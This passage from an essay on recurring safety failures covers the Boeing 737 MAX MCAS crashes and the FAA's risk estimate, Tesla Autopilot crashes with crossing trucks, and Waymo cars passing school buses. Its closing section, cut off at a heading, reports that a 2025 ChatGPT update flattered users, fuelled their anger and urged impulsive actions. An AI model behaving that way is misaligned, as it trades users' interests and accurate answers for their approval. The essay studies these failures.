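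People also differ in which of these readings they tend toward. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency. The questionnaire was developed from the answers of 298 people recruited online, and scores on it predicted how respondents reacted to an imagined near-miss disaster.

Most of this evidence comes from Dillon, Tinsley and a few collaborators, and these later studies extend the 2008 experiments without repeating them. The experiments also ask people to judge a situation on paper, without engineers to consult or a launch date to meet. Evidence from working organizations is therefore useful, and Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University joined Dillon and Tinsley to study airlines' safety records in a paper subtitled "A Cautionary Tale." They found that airlines improved after accidents and after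 near misses in which the danger was plain, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

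## The Lion Air crash before the Ethiopian Airlines crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board and making the danger obvious. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had carried passengers for only 17 months. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Because the Lion Air crash was itself a disaster, "precursor" here means the first of two accidents.

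Within ten days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had certified the 737 MAX, had described the fault that could cause a second crash. Within five weeks, the FAA had a numerical estimate of the risk. It let the aircraft keep flying because it expected pilots to cope with the fault until Boeing changed the software.

### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

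The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more prone to rise at high angles of attack. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

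A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Boeing's engineers set out the consequences in slides dated November 15, 2018, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) printed in the record of a hearing. A faulty vane could lead to a crash as follows:

1. The pilots retract the flaps while flying by hand. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.
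2. The vane gives a reading that is far too high, and MCAS turns the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, this takes about nine seconds.
3. A pilot presses the electric trim switch, which overrides MCAS and brings the nose back up, but also resets the software.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again if the reading is still high.
5. If the pilot keeps reversing less than MCAS has applied, the difference builds up until pulling the column all the way back can no longer hold the nose up.

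Pulling on the column did not stop MCAS. To stop it for good, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. The same false reading could set off other warnings at the same time, including the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

Boeing had evidence during development that a pilot might respond too slowly to an unwanted MCAS activation. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to one and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds.

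In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble countering repeated MCAS activations in flight, one engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but noted that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. In a separate exchange that month, an employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and an engineer incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

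Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 for permission to leave it out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA had agreed.

### The three flights

On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. Indonesia's accident investigators later found that the replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees. When the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker started and kept going. The captain compared the instruments, decided that those on his side were wrong, and gave the controls to the first officer.

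After the flaps came up, the nose began to drop without a command from the crew. The captain cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit gave them one more person to help than most crews would have.

This flight was a near miss, and its crew had solved the problem by using the cutout switches. But in the aircraft's log, the captain reported only the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. He left out the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches. Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still installed.

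The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times. For several minutes the captain kept bringing the nose back up with the trim switch, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back too little each time. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to have pilots use the cutout switches. According to Ethiopia's investigators, the crew did so after MCAS pushed the nose down twice. But the stabilizer was still far out of position, the engines were at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying very fast. The force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn, and the first officer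 reported that manual trim was not working. The flight data suggest that the crew then switched the electric trim back on, after which MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff.

### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots after the first crash

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) followed a day later and gave airlines three days to add new instructions to their flight manuals. Both documents directed pilots to the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, but they explained different things.

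| | Boeing's bulletin | FAA's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Named MCAS | No | No |
| Mentioned the Lion Air crash | Yes | No |
| Nose-down movements could last up to 10 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Movements could restart 5 seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | Yes | No, though its introduction referred to "repeated" commands |
| Pilots should use the cutout switches | Yes | Yes |

The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the directive but then removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, later explained that the name appeared nowhere in the pilots' manuals and might have confused them in an emergency. The FAA wanted pilots to recognize and stop a runaway stabilizer without spending time working out why it was moving. This argument has some force, because the cutout switches stop the stabilizer's motor whatever the cause.

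Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient" to prevent the second accident. She argued that pilots did not learn how MCAS used the sensor, and that what they would see was quite different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The long list of symptoms also did not point clearly to MCAS. One of the nine symptoms was an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet because of a software error that Boeing had known about since August 2017.

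The Ethiopian flight exposed a further weakness in the FAA's new manual text. The text said that electric trim "can be used" to relieve the force on the column before pilots flip the cutout switches, but it did not require this step or warn that the hand wheel might be too stiff to turn at high speed. A crew could therefore follow the central instruction, cut off the electric trim too early and be left with a stabilizer they could not move.

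Boeing described MCAS to its customers on November 10, after many had asked for more information. Newspapers reported on the system within two days. On November 27, Boeing officials met the union representing American Airlines' pilots, and a recording of the meeting later became public. One official described MCAS as "a little bit of software" and argued that it did not depend on one sensor alone, because a trained pilot was part of the system. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

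Before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing was already planning to change the software to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly. An official said at a meeting that the work would take "maybe six weeks-ish." The FAA later planned for the change to be ready in July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

Training also changed little. On January 30, 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots moving from the previous 737 model should learn about MCAS from written material alone. The FAA agreed on March 1 to evaluate this in simulators but warned Boeing that the proposal might not qualify. The tests were scheduled for March 13, but the second crash happened three days earlier.

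### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

The FAA estimates the risk from a known fault using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. Like the estimates for reactor fleets, it multiplies the expected number of events by the probability that each one leads to disaster. FAA engineers completed their analysis of MCAS on December 3, 2018. They estimated that without a software fix, 15.4 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of the fleet, killing about 2,921 people. That was 770 times the threshold of 0.02, above which the FAA must normally order some action.

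The estimate rested on several assumptions:

- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, with a lifetime that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives as 30 years.
- One crew in 100 would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated by mistake, even with the new instructions.
- Each crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

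A regulator deciding whether to ground the aircraft needs a different figure, which is the chance of a crash before the fix arrives. One can estimate it from the FAA's numbers by treating the risk as the same for every aircraft in every year:

4,800 aircraft × 30 years = 144,000 aircraft-years

15.4 crashes ÷ 144,000 = about 0.000107 crashes per aircraft-year

387 aircraft × 7/12 of a year = about 226 aircraft-years

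226 × 0.000107 = about 0.024 crashes

The chance of at least one more crash between early December and July was therefore about 2 percent. This figure is a reconstruction, not the FAA's own, and it uses the fleet's size in March for the whole period. That is reasonable because the fleet was smaller in December and Boeing was adding about 34 aircraft a month. The figure also assumes that airlines would install the new software on every aircraft as soon as it was ready.

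The result also depends on how long the fleet is in service. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* gives 45 years, which would lower the result to 1.6 percent. But if 4,800 was the fleet's eventual size and its average size was half that, the same 15.4 crashes would be spread over half as many aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash before July would rise to nearly 5 percent.

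The FAA's review board examined the analysis in December. According to its form, "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the changes. At 2 percent, with about 190 deaths in each crash, the expected number of deaths before July was between four and five. The aircraft might well have flown without another accident until the fix was installed, but only if the assumption about pilots was roughly right.

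### How much depended on the pilots

Most of the apparent safety came from the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond properly. If the analysis contained no other safeguard between a false activation and a crash, the 15.4 crashes were the 1 percent of activations that crews would fail to handle, and the FAA was expecting about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet. That is one for every 94 aircraft-years, or two to three among the aircraft flying before July. The FAA's figures therefore implied that MCAS would probably malfunction again before the fix, but that the pilots would almost certainly save the aircraft.

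The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the share of crews who fail.

| Crews who fail to respond properly | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.024 | 2% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 70% |

By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced the problem in service. One crew, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, saved the aircraft, and the other crashed. Two cases cannot establish a rate, and neither crew had the instructions that later crews received. But the two cases did not support a rate as low as 1 in 100, so for that figure to be right, nearly all of the improvement had to come from the new instructions.

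If the 737 MAX fleet grew steadily from nothing in May 2017 to about 240 aircraft in October 2018, it had flown for about 170 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that time was less than 2 percent. Either the crash was very bad luck, or the directive had made the aircraft far safer.

There were reasons to doubt that the directive could do so much. The FAA's figure assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds, according to Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). A Boeing test pilot had taken longer than that in 2012, and the committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA. A 2016 dissertation at the University of North Dakota concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock.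 The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had not accounted for the many alarms that would sound while pilots tried to identify the problem.

The number may also have been based on little data. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once estimated the share of crews who would mishandle a different failure. He asked several FAA pilots, got widely varying answers, and settled on 1 in 100. He said the method takes something qualitative and "makes it look quantitative." His account shows how the same figure could enter a calculation like the 737 MAX analysis, although he was not describing that analysis.

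### What the second crash says about the estimate

The FAA's analysis projected 15 crashes over 30 years, or about one every two years, for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. For 387 aircraft, the same rate gives one crash every 24 years. A second crash within five months of the first therefore suggests that the analysis was too optimistic. DeFazio misread it when he called it tragically correct at the hearing in December 2019.

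The Ethiopian Airlines crash does not by itself prove that the FAA's figure was wrong, because an event with a 2 percent chance happens one time in 50. How far the crash should change someone's mind depends on what else they thought possible. Suppose an engineer in December 2018 was 90 percent confident in the FAA's figure that 1 crew in 100 would fail, and gave a 10 percent chance to a figure of 30 in 100. The chance of a crash before July would be about 2 percent under the first figure and 52 percent under the second. After the crash, Bayes' rule would lower the engineer's confidence in the FAA's figure to about 29 percent.

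The events in the cockpit are stronger evidence about the FAA's estimate. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came from the failure that the FAA had analyzed. The crew tried the prescribed remedy, the cutout switches, and still lost control, which suggests that the analysis had treated the response as simpler than it was.

The FAA completed another risk analysis on March 12, 2019, two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and grounded the aircraft on March 13, after China and the European Union had already done so. The 737 MAX resumed carrying passengers in the United States in December 2020, after an FAA directive required new flight-control software, new crew procedures, changes to the stabilizer's wiring and a test of the sensors. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The panel blowout on another 737 MAX in January 2024 was unrelated to MCAS.

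### The committee's criticism and the replies

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the response to the first crash "woefully inadequate." It argued that Boeing and the FAA were too quick to blame the Lion Air pilots and too slow to accept that the design was at fault, and that they gambled with public safety by letting the fleet keep flying and growing while the flaw remained. On February 14, 2019, the FAA's top safety official, Ali Bahrami, briefed DeFazio and a colleague on the Lion Air accident. FAA officials described it at the time as a "one-off," although the agency's own analysis from ten weeks before the briefing had predicted about 15 more accidents.

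Bahrami later told committee staff that he did not know the details of that analysis. He said he was not alarmed that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it had no risk assessment after its redesign, because the cockpit's design depended on pilots stepping in. The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known about the analysis. The agency began reviewing MCAS in January 2019 and concluded in a February draft that Boeing had broken no rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

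The FAA answered that a TARAM is one tool among several and that it would never accept further accidents without acting. It said it had issued the directive within days and had decided to require a design change before the December analysis was complete. A spokesman added that such analyses often overstate risk to be on the safe side. Dickson told the hearing that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. But the agency acknowledged in later written answers that it had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down.

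Boeing told FlightGlobal that its analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. That is probably true, but two analyses that share an assumption about pilots will tend to agree even if the assumption is wrong, and the committee complained that the established process had allowed the aircraft to keep flying.

The committee's strongest point is that Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to prevent a crash until the software was changed, even though one crew had already failed to overcome MCAS. Both knew that changing the software was the permanent solution. The committee was less careful with the figure of 15 crashes, which it cited repeatedly without separating the risk over the life of the fleet from the much smaller risk before July that the FAA had chosen to accept.

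### Investigators' disagreement over the crews

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the misaligned replacement sensor, the incomplete log entry and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. Investigators of the Ethiopian crash could not agree on how much weight to give the different causes.

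Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report of Boeing 737 MAX 2019* (Hamilton, 2022) reported that the NTSB agreed MCAS had pushed the nose down but argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew, who in its view could have recovered by following the procedures then in force. France's accident investigators, who had read the flight recorders, raised similar objections in January 2023. They thought poor coordination between the pilots had contributed even before MCAS first activated.

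The two countries also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault that dated from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that a bird had struck the sensor. The cause affects how often the failure is likely to recur, since better manufacturing would not prevent bird strikes.

The dispute over the crew matters for assigning blame but makes little difference to the risk analysis. The FAA needed to know how often ordinary crews would fail, whether through a mistake or because they were in an impossible position. If the NTSB is right that a better response would have saved flight 302, then real crews were less reliable than the analysis assumed.

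The FAA later accepted part of this in its written answers, acknowledging that its assumptions about response times came from across the industry and did not reflect the full range of pilots' experience worldwide.

### The National Academies' review of the method

In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM. The National Academies published the review in 2022 as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*, which made 13 recommendations. The review could not examine the December 2018 analysis directly because the FAA refused to discuss it with the committee or provide further details. The review's criticisms therefore apply to the method in general, and it did not establish where the 1 in 100 came from.

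Several of the committee's recommendations relate to that figure. The committee wanted the FAA to measure how flight crews, mechanics and cabin crews perform under the range of conditions they meet. It also wanted guidance on handling uncertain inputs, so that analysts would show how much a result changes when an assumption does. It recommended that independent reviewers check the analyses of significant incidents. A reviewer who recalculated the 737 MAX estimate with 1 crew in 10 would have found 154 crashes over the life of the fleet instead of 15.4.

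The committee suggested the NRC's risk analysis of nuclear plants as a model for a more quantitative approach. The FAA would have needed more people to follow that model. According to The Columbian, the agency had one recognized expert in TARAM and no regular training in how to do an analysis. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who served on the committee, said there had once been two or three experts, but the others had retired or left.

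## Tesla Autopilot crashes with crossing trucks in 2016 and 2019

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died. Another Tesla driver died in the same way at Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019. This is probably the clearest case since 2016 of an AI failure recurring in nearly the same form. Boeing had not changed MCAS when it failed a second time, but by 2019 Tesla had replaced Autopilot's cameras, computer and much of its software.

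### The two crashes

Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with automatic steering inside a lane. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

At Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a 2015 Model S on a divided highway with side roads. The road was straight and the weather was clear. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The Tesla's data contained no sign that its sensors had identified the trailer as a moving or stationary object, and the car gave no warning and did not brake.

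The car's emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. It could also respond to an object the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected it too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, later tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. None of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their emergency brakes for that situation.

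Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the driver's 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It warned him seven times to hold the wheel, and six of those warnings were followed by a chime. A touch on the wheel was enough to restart the countdown to the next warning. He last adjusted the system almost two minutes before the crash, when he set the speed to 74 mph.

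In Delray Beach, a truck slowed but did not stop at a stop sign, then pulled out of a farm driveway at about 11 mph. A 2018 Model 3 hit the trailer at 69 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Autopilot was on, and the driver apparently had not steered in the eight seconds before the crash (Levin, 2019, *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*).

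| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Driver's reaction | None | None |
| Probable cause | The truck driver failed to yield, and the car's driver relied too much on automation | The same |
| Contributing causes | Autopilot's design let the driver stop paying attention and use it against Tesla's guidance | Autopilot's design let the driver stop paying attention, Tesla failed to limit where it worked, and NHTSA had no method of checking for such limits |

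Tesla first attributed the Williston crash to Autopilot and the driver both failing to notice a white trailer against a bright sky. The Delray Beach crash happened before sunrise, so a bright sky cannot explain both. The sensors may have failed differently in the two crashes. The newer sensors in the Delray Beach car may have missed the trailer, or they may have detected it without the system classifying it as a hazard.

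### Why replacing the parts did not prevent a second crash

The Model S had one forward camera, a radar and image-recognition technology from a supplier, Mobileye. Tesla and Mobileye stopped working together in 2016. The Model 3 had eight cameras, a forward radar, a different computer and vision software that Tesla wrote.

Tesla had also changed the warnings. In the Williston car, a driver going faster than 45 mph could keep their hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first alert. A software update in September 2016 cut the maximum to about three minutes and locked drivers out of automatic steering after three warnings.

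The new warnings addressed the long periods of inattention at Williston, but they could not have helped at Delray Beach, where the driver's hands were off the wheel for only eight seconds. Even a European rule that the NTSB cited as a stricter model allowed 15 seconds before the first warning.

In both 2016 and 2019, drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads that trucks cross. Tesla's manual said automatic steering was intended for highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but the software did not enforce this, even though it already classified roads. Earlier in the 2016 Williston trip, it had limited the car to 5 mph over the speed limit on an undivided road, but it would have allowed 90 mph on the highway where the crash happened. Tesla could therefore have blocked Autopilot on both fatal roads without a better camera.

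Tesla changed Autopilot a great deal after the Williston crash, but the new version could still let an inattentive driver hit a crossing truck, so the warning from that crash still applied. Similarly, a developer of another AI system who responds to an incident by pointing out that a newer model has replaced the old one still has to show that the new model no longer fails in that way. For Autopilot, Tesla could have checked this by repeating NHTSA's track test with the new hardware, among other ways.

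The failure was also rare enough to be easy to dismiss. Tesla said in May 2019 that its drivers had covered more than a billion miles on Autopilot. With two known deaths of this kind, the rate was at most one per 500 million miles. At that rate, hardly any owner would ever see such a crash, but a fleet covering a billion Autopilot miles a year would have about two a year.

### The 2017 recommendations and the 2023 recall

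In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent their systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to tell whether a driver was paying attention. The Board considered force on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention because driving is a visual task and someone can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It also asked NHTSA to check that carmakers had built in these limits, and to require them to report crashes and the miles driven on automation.

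The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. The other five carmakers replied to the recommendations, but Tesla gave no formal response, and the Board's chair was still asking for one in October 2021.

NHTSA had the power to act, but it had closed its first investigation in January 2017, eight months before the recommendations. The investigation, which covered 43,781 cars according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), found no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. This was a reasonable finding about the emergency brakes, since no carmaker's brakes handled crossing traffic. But the design also let a driver ignore the road for minutes at a time, and checking whether a car performs as designed cannot reveal a hazard in the design itself.

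Tesla maintained that the driver was responsible. It told drivers, in the manual and on the car's display, to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla said that the driver had taken his hands off the wheel immediately after turning Autopilot on, and that the system was safe when an attentive driver used it properly.

The NTSB agreed that both drivers had been inattentive but disagreed about how a manufacturer should respond to inattention, because research had long shown that people are bad at passively monitoring automation. Christopher Hart, a Board member, added that very few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" might make the public think the car needed no attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for another fatal Florida crash from 2019 to the driver, who had been reaching for his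 phone, and one-third to Tesla.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, it led to a recall of just over two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but sent a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on automatic steering. The update still allowed drivers to use automatic steering on roads with cross traffic.

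NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes by the time it closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It analyzed 467 of them and found 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse by drivers. NHTSA immediately opened a separate inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked, because Tesla had reported 20 crashes in cars that already had the recall's software update.

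In January 2026 Tesla stopped including automatic steering as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada. Buyers who want it must now pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that still requires an attentive driver. The change does not remove Autopilot from cars that already have it.

### What crash rates per mile can show

Tesla also defended Autopilot with statistics after the Williston crash. It said that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven on Autopilot, while the United States as a whole had one traffic death every 94 million miles.

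One death in 130 million miles is too few to support a comparison between Autopilot and the national rate. At the national rate, that distance would produce about 1.4 deaths on average, with one or none about 60 percent of the time. Even at twice that rate, there would be one or none about 24 percent of the time. The national figure also includes motorcyclists, pedestrians and people in old cars, who are more likely to die than the driver of a new luxury sedan.

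Tesla later published quarterly rates for all serious crashes, which happen often enough to calculate a rate. For the first quarter of 2019, when the Delray Beach crash happened, it reported one crash per 2.87 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.76 million with it off, and gave a national figure of one per 436,000 miles. But Tesla mostly counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure included many less serious ones.

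Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids that problem, but people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autopilot has no effect on safety. Drivers crash once per 4 million miles on freeways and once per million miles elsewhere, whether or not it is on. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles and 50 percent of other miles are on freeways, the rates per million miles are:

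Autopilot on: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325, or one crash per 3.1 million miles

Autopilot off: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625, or one crash per 1.6 million miles

A system that has no effect on safety would thus appear to cut crashes by almost half, a larger gap than Tesla reported. Autopilot may still have prevented some crashes, but no one could tell from Tesla's published averages whether it did.

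Mileage data can also be wrong. When NHTSA closed its first investigation, it reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40 percent less often after the company installed automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to get the data and found in 2019 that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent. This doesn't prove that automatic steering was dangerous, because those cars were not necessarily typical, but it does show that NHTSA's 40 percent figure was unreliable.

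Miles driven are also a poor measure of exposure to this failure. The risk depends on how often a car on Autopilot meets a truck crossing its path, and how often the driver is not looking when it does. A million freeway miles may include no crossing trucks. When a driver brakes for the truck and prevents a crash, no one outside Tesla learns that the system failed, and Tesla may not either.

### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

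Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In 2025 its cars began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms extended, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Each pass was a near miss at worst, but many of the buses had cameras that recorded passing cars, so the violations left evidence.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

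Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on every car between November 5 and 17. On December 2 it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo finished the fix eight weeks after the first known case, while Tesla's recall came more than seven years after the Williston crash. Waymo had some advantages because it owned all the cars, could update them itself, and had no human driver to blame.

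Waymo was also under outside pressure. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a news report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a school bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). On November 24 Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas, and asked Waymo whether it planned a recall.

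The violations continued after the fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before November 17. Austin school officials pointed to at least three incidents after that date, according to The Washington Times (2025). By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

One of the later incidents happened for a different reason. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

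Waymo's fix addressed software that gave too much weight to staying out of a bus's way. It could not correct a person who misjudged the scene, so the January incident does not show that the original fault had returned. At Williston and Delray Beach, different parts failed to prevent the same kind of crash, whereas in Austin a human safeguard introduced a new way for the same violation to happen.

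NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's 24 incidents cannot account for that majority, since the district had documented 19 of them within a week of the fix, so NHTSA must also have counted incidents that are not in Austin's tally. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six, but NHTSA is keeping its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

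The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and about 50 more before NHTSA opened its new inquiry. If NHTSA had counted 15 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have dropped from about 1.9 a week to 0.5. School holidays and changes in the size of the fleet would also complicate the comparison.

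A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo drove past illegally. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). No comparable figure exists for Autopilot and crossing trucks. If NHTSA publishes Waymo's answer, researchers will be able to calculate a failure rate for each software version.

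That rate would not measure how often a violation injures someone. By the calculation used for the shuttle's foam, 24 harmless passes are consistent with a chance of injury as high as 12 percent per pass. The true chance is probably much lower, because Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working as its cars passed the buses. But in one Austin incident, a car moved off while a student was crossing the street. A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, but NHTSA (2026) is investigating that collision separately. The NTSB's investigation of the school-bus incidents was still open in November 2026.

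## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the deaths alleged in lawsuits

When a chatbot fails, usually only the user sees it, and any harm may build up over months of private conversation, whereas a car that illegally passes a school bus does so in public, often on camera. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made it flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Families have also sued chatbot companies over deaths, at least two of which happened before the update.

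### The update and the rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed how the new version praised them. One complained in a forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model was calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

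By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

That account attributed the flattery mostly to too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" on his blog, but compared the longer account of May 2 to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The May 2 account also covers the decision to release the update.

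### How users' approval outweighed the check on flattery

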